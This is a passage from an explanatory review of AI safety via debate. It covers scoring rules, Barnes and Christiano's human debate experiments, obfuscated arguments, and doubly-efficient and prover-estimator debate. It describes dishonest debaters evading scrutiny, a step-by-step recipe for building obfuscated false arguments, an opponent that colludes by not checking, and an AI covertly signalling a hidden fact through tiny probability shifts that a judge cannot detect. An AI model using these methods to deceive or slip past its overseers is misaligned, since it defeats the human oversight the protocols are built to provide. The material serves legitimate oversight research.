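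In the twelve-fact debate, suppose Alice has discovered only five of her ten facts. She states all five, Bob states his two, and the totals are 5 and 6. More turns would not help her, and a judge who assumes a silent debater has nothing left will rule "no". Shin nevertheless found a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator can use a simple rule that requires only the probabilities of the possible facts of the case, with no estimate of how well informed each party is.

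### A rule announced in advance

The sceptical customer assumes a low grade because that is a sensible response to a restaurant that hides its certificate, not because of an earlier commitment. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, the judge instead commits to a rule before the debate. The rule sets each debater's probability of winning for every pair of submissions they could make. The debaters know the rule and submit at the same time.

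The paper's main example is a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 increases, of which 32 point one way and 8 the other. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can produce four, so a simple count ends in a tie. But the economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets of four, and the other among only 70. The politician can set a rule that rewards having more choice, and might announce, for instance, that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

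Under a more systematic rule, the politician marks about one in 222 of the possible sets at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and the politician tosses a coin in advance for each pair of marked sets to decide which would win. The economist with 32 cases has about 162 marked sets on average, while the other usually has none. Even if the other has one, the economist with 32 cases can almost certainly find a marked set that beats it. Some rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035 per cent of the time.

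This works only if each economist knows what the other could submit. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all possible submissions and let the higher-ranked one win. The chance of error is then at most 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2 per cent.

A random ranking would also help Alice in the twelve-fact debate. With two facts each, she has 45 possible pairs and Bob has one, so she would win 45 times in 46. But these odds depend only on how many facts each side has, not on their weight. If Bob's two facts weighed 6 each, "no" would be true by 12 to 10, and Alice would still win 45 times in 46. A judge who uses such a rule must already know that the side with more arguments is usually right.

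Having more arguments can hurt the side that deserves to win. In one example, which works like rock-paper-scissors, the deserving debater always holds the one move that beats the opponent's, and the judge can use a rule that never errs. If the deserving debater instead has all three moves but can't tell which one the opponent holds, every rule errs at least one time in six.

The best rule may be hard to find. Given a rule, a computer can calculate how often it errs in time polynomial in the size of the game's full description. Deciding whether there is a rule that never errs is NP-complete, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The description can also be enormous. In the minimum-wage example, the rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

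The error bounds assume that the judge can enforce any rule, but in a turn-by-turn debate the judge can't. The judge hears Bob's reply to what Alice said but not the replies he had planned to her other possible statements. Suppose Alice chooses left or right, and then Bob chooses left or right. If both choose left, the judge can't tell whether Bob had planned to choose left in any case or to copy Alice, so the judge can't reward one plan and punish the other. Whether similar error bounds hold under this restriction is an open question.

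### Whether the judge must be able to follow the whole argument

A judge who can check single facts may still be unable to see how they support a conclusion. Many researchers have hoped to solve this through factored cognition, the idea that hard questions can be split into pieces a person can handle. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asked whether debate could work without this assumption. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied at length in the comments.

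Shah distinguished two versions of the assumption. In the strong version, a person can find the right breakdown into subquestions. In the weak version, a breakdown exists in which a person could check every step, but someone else may have to find it. Shah argued that debate needs only the weak version, together with debaters who can find the breakdown.

Demski wanted to rely instead on "defeaters", explanations that show the judge what is wrong with an argument. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a defeater, including every bad defeater. The judge can then assess each statement on its merits, without presuming that unchallenged claims about a huge computation are true. Demski's claim for this kind of debate was weaker than the PSPACE theorem. It would handle problems like those in NP, where a person can check a proposed answer, and later turns would correct the judge's mistakes about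 the opening statement.

Demski worried that a beaten debater would keep arguing dishonestly in the hope of getting the last word. The essay therefore proposes a non-zero-sum game. A debater gains 1 point for apparently defeating the previous argument, loses 2 points when the opponent does the same, and can concede without losing more points. If the loss were only 1 point, a liar would come out ahead on average, because the liar gains a point immediately and loses it only if the debate continues. With a loss of 2, a liar loses points on average against an opponent who always exposes the lie, provided the debate is more likely than not to continue.

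Shah replied that the ordinary zero-sum game already has an honest equilibrium if the weak version of factored cognition holds. As in the debate about primes, Alice answers honestly, and Bob has to either concede or dispute one of the subanswers behind her answer. If the tree of subanswers is finite and the debate is long enough, they reach a claim that the judge can check, and Alice wins.

Demski pointed out that Bob might refuse to follow Alice's tree of arguments. If she breaks 2 + 2 = 4 into smaller sums, he can reply that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5, and draw her into an endless argument of his own. Shah's proof therefore needs a rule that makes Bob say which of Alice's claims is false. Shah suggested that the debate could also explore both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

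Shah also found that the new scoring could discourage an honest debater from challenging a lie. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob has an honest objection. Objecting earns him 1 point, but he then loses 2 if Alice answers with another convincing falsehood, so objecting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below one half. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

A more general objection applies to any scoring rule. If every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, and no rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski accepted this and added a note conceding that the essay offers little reason to prefer the new scoring. Demski also conceded that the zero-sum game has an honest equilibrium, though a very weak one if the losing debater can do just as well by lying.

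Shah conceded in turn that the assumption about defeaters does not imply even the weak version of factored cognition. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish but no evidence survives, there is no argument for the true answer that a judge could check, in one step or in many. Shah thought the right answer in such a debate would be that nobody can tell from the available information, and that a debater who says so can challenge the opponent to do better.

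So an honest equilibrium requires that at least some honest arguments leave the opponent with no convincing reply, though not that every question have a breakdown the judge could follow. Demski had been assuming something weaker, that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find than honest replies. By the end of the exchange, Demski accepted that this assumption could support a claim about how debaters behave in training but not one about equilibrium, because players in equilibrium would know every convincing lie. This left Demski somewhat less confident in debate.

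## Arguments whose error neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob won because he knew the true count for every range Alice mentioned. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who worked on debate at OpenAI, set up debates between people to test whether the honest debater also wins when the debaters know the right answer but can't work out everything connected with it. They found rules that countered most dishonest tactics, but none that countered a long false argument whose error neither debater could find.

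### Debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first experiments, from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood physics debated a question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew much less physics had to pick between them. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One example is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

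At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in turns of up to 350 characters, and workers from the website Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team then brought in better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could often steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were all true but pointed to the wrong answer.

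The team responded by structuring the debates. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and the judge decides the whole debate on the narrow claim left in the last round.

This made evasion harder but ambiguity more useful. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. (Displacement is the amount of water a floating object pushes aside.) If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't show that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater can attack only one step, and the dishonest debater then adopts whichever meaning protects that step.

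The team's answer was cross-examination. A copy of each debater is saved whenever the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. (In the circuit protocol of the same name, Bob instead points to a bad gate.) People can't be copied, so one version for human debaters went back to the earlier round whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and replayed the debate from there.

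In theory, cross-examination also helps when a claim is too long for the judge to read. In the debate about a program with 2^100 steps, Alice had to write down everything in the computer's memory at the halfway point. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can only describe it loosely, and she can change what she means later. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of her from earlier in the debate about single bits of the memory. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

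By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added further rules, described in *Debate update*. Debaters could argue about whether a set of true claims was misleading as a whole. A debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim came next, so repeatedly returning to a side issue lowered their score. The scoring of probabilities also changed. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent, the dishonest debater looks better 98 times in 100. Under the new scoring, they lost more in the other two cases than they gained in the 98.

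The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The work was closer to trial and error than to a controlled study, and Barnes later told the interviewer Daniel Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it.

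### An error with no known location

One early debate was about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to go equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so its water went farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was at fault.

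Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument that both debaters know contains an error neither can locate. Its few false steps are enough to invalidate it, but the argument is too long for anyone to find them by searching. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Cross-examination catches a debater who changes her story, but Alice means the same thing by each claim throughout, and every copy of her gives the same answers. Bob can learn exactly what she claims without learning which claim is false. With access to her internal activations, which Irving and colleagues suggested, he might see that she doesn't believe her conclusion, but he wouldn't find the error there, because she doesn't know where it is either.

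### Testing a number and factoring it

A debate about whether a large number is prime shows how this can happen. Quick tests can prove that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without using its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long. Factoring such numbers is much harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

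Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct an obfuscated argument from the fact that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Let x be the product of two large secret primes of similar length, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, she can divide the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but she sets the boundaries so that a factor seems equally likely to be in any interval. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it into ten again.

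Bob has run the test, so he knows that one claim is false. If he could reliably pick the false one, he could repeat this at every level until a single number remained, and he would have factored x. Alice only has to write down the boundaries, which doesn't require factoring x. Li and colleagues make the general point that finding the false part of an argument may take far more computation than producing the argument.

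The theorem of Irving and colleagues still holds here. Bob's winning strategy is to name the interval that contains the factor each time. A debater with unlimited computing power could follow this strategy, but one running on a real computer couldn't.

### The odds of finding the error by chance

If Bob can only guess, he picks the one false claim among q with probability 1/q. To reach the error through d levels, he has to guess right at every level, which has probability 1/q^d. With ten claims at each of three levels, he finds the error in one of every 1,000 debates on average, and Alice wins the other 999 with a false answer.

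Bob would have to repeat the debate about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of finding the error at least once. The judge could check all 1,000 claims at the lowest level with less effort and be certain of finding it. Neither method is feasible for RSA-2048, the 617-digit number that Barnes and Christiano use as their example, because it would take about 308 levels of ten intervals each to reach a single number.

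Bob's odds are better if the argument contains many errors, but they may still be too low. Barnes and colleagues consider a count like the one in the prime debate, where both debaters know the correct total but can only estimate the counts for smaller ranges until the ranges become very small. Suppose Alice overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly. After three splits, her count for the range Bob is examining is one too high. At each later split, he has only an even chance of following the error. If the debate takes twenty splits, seventeen remain, so he reaches a false count once in 131,072 debates on average.

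A dishonest debater may need only a draw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way to force one. Barnes told Filan that she worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because debates that always end in a draw are useless.

### Honest arguments of the same shape

Honest debaters sometimes need long arguments that would fail if one step were wrong, so a judge who refused to trust any such argument would sometimes reject true claims. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that x is composite, and supports this with a test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest Bob can reply that the proof contains an error he can't find, which is what an honest Bob would say about the ten intervals. In both debates the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says an error is unlikely and another who says it is likely. Checking one step is unlikely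 to help the judge tell the arguments apart, because every step of the true argument is correct and so is almost every step of the false one.

A judge who trusts the argument unless Bob finds an error will accept false claims, so the debate loses soundness. Distrusting the argument instead leads the judge to reject true claims, which sacrifices completeness. Barnes emphasized completeness when commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes rules meant to address the problem. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough for soundness, but it gives up some true answers that debate was supposed to deliver.

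Barnes and Christiano didn't think the primality example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of x, so Bob's failure to find one counts against him. They were more worried about arguments where nobody can say how hard an error should be to find. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

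Their main evidence came from physics. They thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which answers to smaller questions support the answers above them. A reader near the top can't tell which half of the tree contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim.

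The honest arguments they wrote for comparison were also long, with around 30 claims when less than half of each tree was written out. For the honest side to win on one of the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If 30 independent claims each have a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 74 per cent. At 98 per cent each, it falls to 55 per cent. Few judges could tell 98 per cent confidence from 99 per cent, yet the difference could determine whether they should accept the argument.

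Honest arguments get this long because experts don't reason in steps that a layperson can check. A physicist may rely on concepts and instincts built up over years, and must replace them with explicit argument when the judge doesn't share them. An AI system could have the same difficulty with a rule of thumb that it trusts because it worked during training. Barnes explained to Filan that the honest debater would have to state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and let the opponent dispute one half. The system won't have kept those records, so neither debater could carry out this exchange well.

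### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for obfuscated arguments, which works exactly in formal logic. Suppose F is false and Alice wants to prove it. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false. She then supports each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

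| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| If B implies A, then A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies that A implies F | A is true and C is true |
| If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If the three statements are independent, each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds Alice has 1,024 claims, and each has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being false.

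The method is less precise for physics. Alice picks a claim that would support her answer. The claim must be probably true if her answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

It is uncertain how widely this works. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do it, and that the team had mostly judged the examples by eye. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told "not systematically". In 2025 Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

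### Whether a judge could recognise one

The same reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to prove it to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that arguments about energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

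Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could search the other's for unsupported statements. This works only if the arguments are short enough to write out. It reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, where a fast judge who can toss coins checks a proof of manageable length. Barnes and Christiano had found the same limit for debaters who run in polynomial time.

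A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims, and we may be able to identify when this is possible. It is easy with prime factors, because a search reveals almost nothing until it finds a factor. In many other tasks, such as finding the best product to buy, more work tends to produce better answers, so Bob can often win with more resources. Nobody in the exchange could show that the hard cases always have a feature that a judge could use.

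In 2025, Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that new rules might detect whether the debaters would know where to look for an error. In the proof that a primality test works, for example, a mathematician can quickly judge whether a proposed step is correct, but no such knowledge helps with the ten intervals. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and added that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, so it is little reassurance that they did not find it.

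## The case that better rules restore the guarantee

An obfuscated argument succeeds because Bob can't do all the reasoning needed to find the false step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the debaters argue only about computations that both can carry out in full. They prove that, under suitable rules, an honest debater with modest computing power beats any opponent, even one with unlimited power.

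The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. An honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge does far less than that. The motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and checking that takes human judgement. But having experts read a whole contract to produce a single training example would be far too expensive.

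### When the judge's answers are fixed

The debaters and the judge first agree on a program, a list of instructions that includes some steps asking for a human judgement. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes". She writes down the result of every step, including her predictions of what people would say. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it by asking a person at most one question.

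These are the rules of the circuit protocol, in which Bob pointed to a bad gate, except that some steps now depend on human judgement and the honest debaters have limited computing power. If Alice's claim is false, her record must contain a wrong step, however much computing power she has, and Bob can find it by running the program himself and comparing results. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help a dishonest Bob either, because an honest Alice's record has no wrong step for him to name.

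Suppose the program takes a million steps, and 10,000 of them require a human judgement. Someone who didn't trust Alice would have to put all 10,000 questions to people, but after a debate the judge puts at most one to them.

The false ten-interval argument that a number x is prime fails under these rules. If the agreed program divides x by every number up to the square root of x, Alice has to record every division, and for RSA-2048 there are about 10^308 of them, too many to write down. If the program is a quick primality test, she can write the record, but any record that ends in "prime" contains a wrong step, which Bob finds by running the test.

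Brown-Cohen and colleagues also adapt the debate in which Alice gives the contents of the computer's memory at a midpoint and Bob picks a half. A million-step program takes 20 rounds, and Bob finds the false half by running the program. The judge still asks at most one question, but must read the memory about 20 times.

### When the judge's answers vary

Raters may disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, with perhaps three in four saying yes. The second protocol therefore treats each answer as a random draw, which makes the program's output random too. The correct answer to the debated question is "yes" if the program outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it outputs "yes" less than one third of the time.

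Alice can now cheat by picking an unlikely answer at each step, as in the weather simulation, and Bob can't call any single answer impossible. The protocol prevents this by making her state probabilities and then drawing the answers at random from those probabilities.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The program is a plan for reviewing the literature: find the studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Alice carries out the plan, and each step goes like this:

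1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. For the question of whether a particular study has a clear flaw, she says 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, she records a yes, and otherwise a no. Here 0.43 is below 0.75, so she records that the study has a flaw.
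4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that her probability was wrong. The judge then puts this one question to raters many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Bob never stops the debate, the program's final output decides it.

In the second step, one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair. If Bob picks his number uniformly at random, adding it to Alice's and keeping only the fractional part gives a uniformly random result, whatever number she supplies. Alice can cheat only by misstating a probability, and Bob can check each probability she states against his own estimate.

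### The Lipschitz condition

The judge estimates a probability from a sample, so the rules have to tolerate small errors, and a dishonest Alice can make a small error at every step. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 0.9999, the program outputs "yes" about 90 per cent of the time. If Alice states each probability as 0.9989, a tenth of a percentage point too low, the output is "yes" only 33 per cent of the time, and the result changes from the correct "yes" to "no".

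The theorem therefore covers only programs that limit this effect. Let M be the program, O the oracle that gives people's actual answers, and O′ any other oracle. The program is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P(M outputs 1 on x with O) − P(M outputs 1 on x with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

If every stated probability is within 0.001 of the truth, the chance of each final output changes by less than 0.001 × K. In the example, K has to be more than 570. A program that takes a majority vote is much less sensitive to these errors. With 1,000 questions, each answered yes with probability two thirds, K is about 5, and with a million questions it is still below 6.

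The proof depends on this condition. As long as Alice's misstatements are too small for Bob to challenge successfully, the debate behaves as if she had run the same program with a slightly different oracle. The protocol keeps the difference between the two oracles below 1/d, where d is 150K rounded up. The chance of a "yes" therefore changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

### What the theorem guarantees

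The table lists the resources each protocol needs, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the program and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, full record | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Varying answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

With fixed answers, the honest side always wins. With varying answers, an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. The program itself may be right only slightly more than two thirds of the time, and misstated probabilities and unlucky samples lower the debate's accuracy a little further. But if the debate is repeated independently about 130 times, the honest side wins the majority 99 per cent of the time.

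If K stays fixed, the number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the program. But the judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples of the disputed step, which is about 20 million even when K is 1, so the debate saves human effort only on programs that need more than 20 million judgements. A more careful proof could probably reduce this figure a good deal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, using different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. For long programs, the dependence on K² matters more than the constants. K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

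The paper restates the result as a zero-sum game in which a strategy is any program that could play a debater's part. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge rules for her, and Bob's is one minus that. (These payoffs sum to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how anyone should play.) If the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that runs within the stated time and gives her a payoff of at least 3/5 whatever strategy Bob uses. If it is false, Bob has a strategy that gives him at least 3/5 whatever strategy Alice uses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the honest side's expected payoff is at least 0.2 per debate. The same honest strategy works against every opponent, so the honest side doesn't need to know its opponent's plan.

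### Earlier work on competing provers

Complexity theorists had studied such contests as refereed games since around 1990. In these games, two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince an efficient verifier of opposite answers, each exchanging private messages with the verifier. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes the main results. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that one round of private messages decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. Polynomially many rounds decide exactly those in EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Public debate with polynomially many turns only reaches PSPACE. Private messages prevent a liar from adjusting a story to what the other prover has said.

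Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) applied the idea to cloud computing in *Refereed delegation of computation*, where a client with a weak computer sends the same computation to several servers. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers. In Kol and Raz's protocol, the honest prover needs only time polynomial in the size of the circuit under dispute, so an efficient honest side was not new in 2023 either. *Refereed Learning* (2025) uses two competing provers to help a learner assess models it can't inspect.

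Brown-Cohen and colleagues added a judge whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Feige and Kilian's methods turn a computation into algebra, which is impossible when some of its steps are human judgements. The judge's opacity is also why debate uses two provers instead of one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, nevertheless look for cases where one prover is enough, because they doubt both that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful.

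The first of these doubts has little force against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side wins however strong its opponent is. The second is more serious, because the theorem guarantees nothing if Alice's claim is false and Bob doesn't check it or colludes with her. Under the theorem, checking wins Bob the debate more often than not, so he has a reason to check, but only if he is trying to win.

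Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check answers. In one version, if the result holds when 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the verifier makes on the order of 100 checks, however many times the computation queries the oracle. Like the debate with varying answers, their protocol is useful only for computations that tolerate small errors.

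### The whole argument must be written out

Bob can always find the error because Alice has written down every step in a form that people could judge. This requirement excludes many of the problems that debate was supposed to handle. Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as solving "a more limited class of problems" than the original proposal. Suppose Alice is an AI system that writes software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their prover-estimator paper that she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A human reviewer would normally ask only about the parts that looked suspicious.

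*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, considers whether such a written argument always exists. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both kinds of computation. The extended Church–Turing thesis assumes that a standard idealised computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, people could in principle judge a longer version of any argument that an AI system can judge. But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. If the AI's version has 10,000 steps, Alice has to write 100 million steps if the slowdown is quadratic and a trillion if it is cubic. For a rule of thumb learned in training, the only argument that people could judge might be as long as the training data.

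The protocol also requires the debaters to know a lot about human judgement. When K is 1, the proof requires an honest Alice to state every probability to within 1/1,200 of the true share of people who would say yes. She can do this in the model because she can consult the human-judgement oracle as often as she likes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and leave open whether debaters with only approximate knowledge of human judgement could still win.

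### Setting the opponent a related problem

Alice could write only the short version of her argument and expand just the step that Bob disputes. If the short version has 10,000 steps and each expands into 10,000 more, she writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But the steps of the short version may be problems that neither debater can solve, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting Bob challenge Alice to show that she can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved, instead of disputing a step. In the debate about whether x is prime, Alice claims to know that none of the ten intervals contains a factor. Bob multiplies two large primes of his choice and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate about the product's factors. If the copy can't answer, Bob may continue the debate on his own problem, where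 he knows the solution and can expose any lie. If it answers correctly, he has to dispute a step of Alice's original argument.

This works only if Bob can make up problems to which he secretly knows the answer, and Alice cannot tell these problems from the ones in real debates. Multiplying two primes meets both conditions if Bob picks his primes the same way as whoever made x.

The post also gives a case in which Bob can't make up such problems. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any text into a string of fixed length, and the only practical way to get a particular kind of string is to try many texts. If the problem is to find an addition to a given text that makes the hash meet a fixed target, Bob can't produce a solved example without doing the search himself. But if each problem comes with its own target, he can choose the addition first, compute the hash, and use the result as the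 target. He needs some freedom in choosing the problem, which not every kind of problem allows.

A reader of the post pointed out a further difficulty. Alice might have made x herself and so know its factors. She could then honestly say "I don't know" about Bob's number and still be right about x. Her failure on Bob's number counts against her claim about x only if the two problems are equally hard for her. The reply accepted this: "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through". Nobody had found a useful way to state that two problems are similar enough. The reply promised a different protocol with better properties.

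### What else a winning argument can convey

Even if none of these difficulties arises and the honest side wins, it may have many ways to win and can choose among them for its own reasons. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is unsafe with only accurate evidence, while picking the evidence that makes neglected maintenance look like the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also forms a view about maintenance, which nobody had debated.

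When a question has several correct answers, the choice among them can convey information. Suppose Alice has to name one faulty part in a warehouse, and three quarters of the faulty parts are in one half of it. If she searches at random, the part she names will come from that half three times in four, so her answer also hints at where the faults are concentrated. If she deliberately searches one half more often than the other, she can use her choice to signal something else, and every part she names will still be faulty.

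To measure this, Holland and colleagues use the protocol with varying answers. Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values. At every step she estimates the probability honestly, then shifts her estimate by a small amount Δ, up for one value and down for the other. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's chance of outputting "yes". Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully.

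As the shifts accumulate, the judge's view of the debate reveals more about the hidden fact. The amount of information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds. Doubling the number of rounds doubles this lower bound, and doubling the shift quadruples it, up to a cap that depends on how uncertain the fact was at the start. The result assumes that the outcome of each step is uncertain, with a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.

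This leak is slow. When K is 1, the largest shift that is sure to leave Alice's chances almost unchanged is about 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. Alice could convey her message much faster by selecting evidence about a bridge, but the theorem doesn't measure that kind of selection.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also stop the debate when Alice's probabilities over a recent stretch of rounds have leaned consistently in one direction, even if each was acceptable alone. Random errors mostly cancel over a long stretch but a constant shift doesn't, so a longer stretch exposes a smaller shift. Under this rule, an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while an Alice whose constant shift is large enough to detect wins at most one debate in 150.

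This requires the judge to sample every step in the stretch instead of one. Catching the smallest shifts would take a stretch as long as the whole debate, so the judge would have to check every step, which debate was meant to avoid. The rule also detects only a constant lean. If Alice shifted her probabilities up and down in a pattern that a reader knew in advance, the average shift would stay near zero and Bob would have nothing to object to.

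## Whether the honest side must be able to find the error

Doubly-efficient debate lets Bob find the error by making Alice write out her whole argument, whereas prover-estimator debate doesn't require him to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published this second protocol in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to say which of his estimates is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

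Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing code in which a programmer has put all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the function contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably can't point to one either. In recursive debate, the reviewer would lose unless they named the faulty part. Here the reviewer only needs to be about as unsure as the evidence warrants.

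### One round

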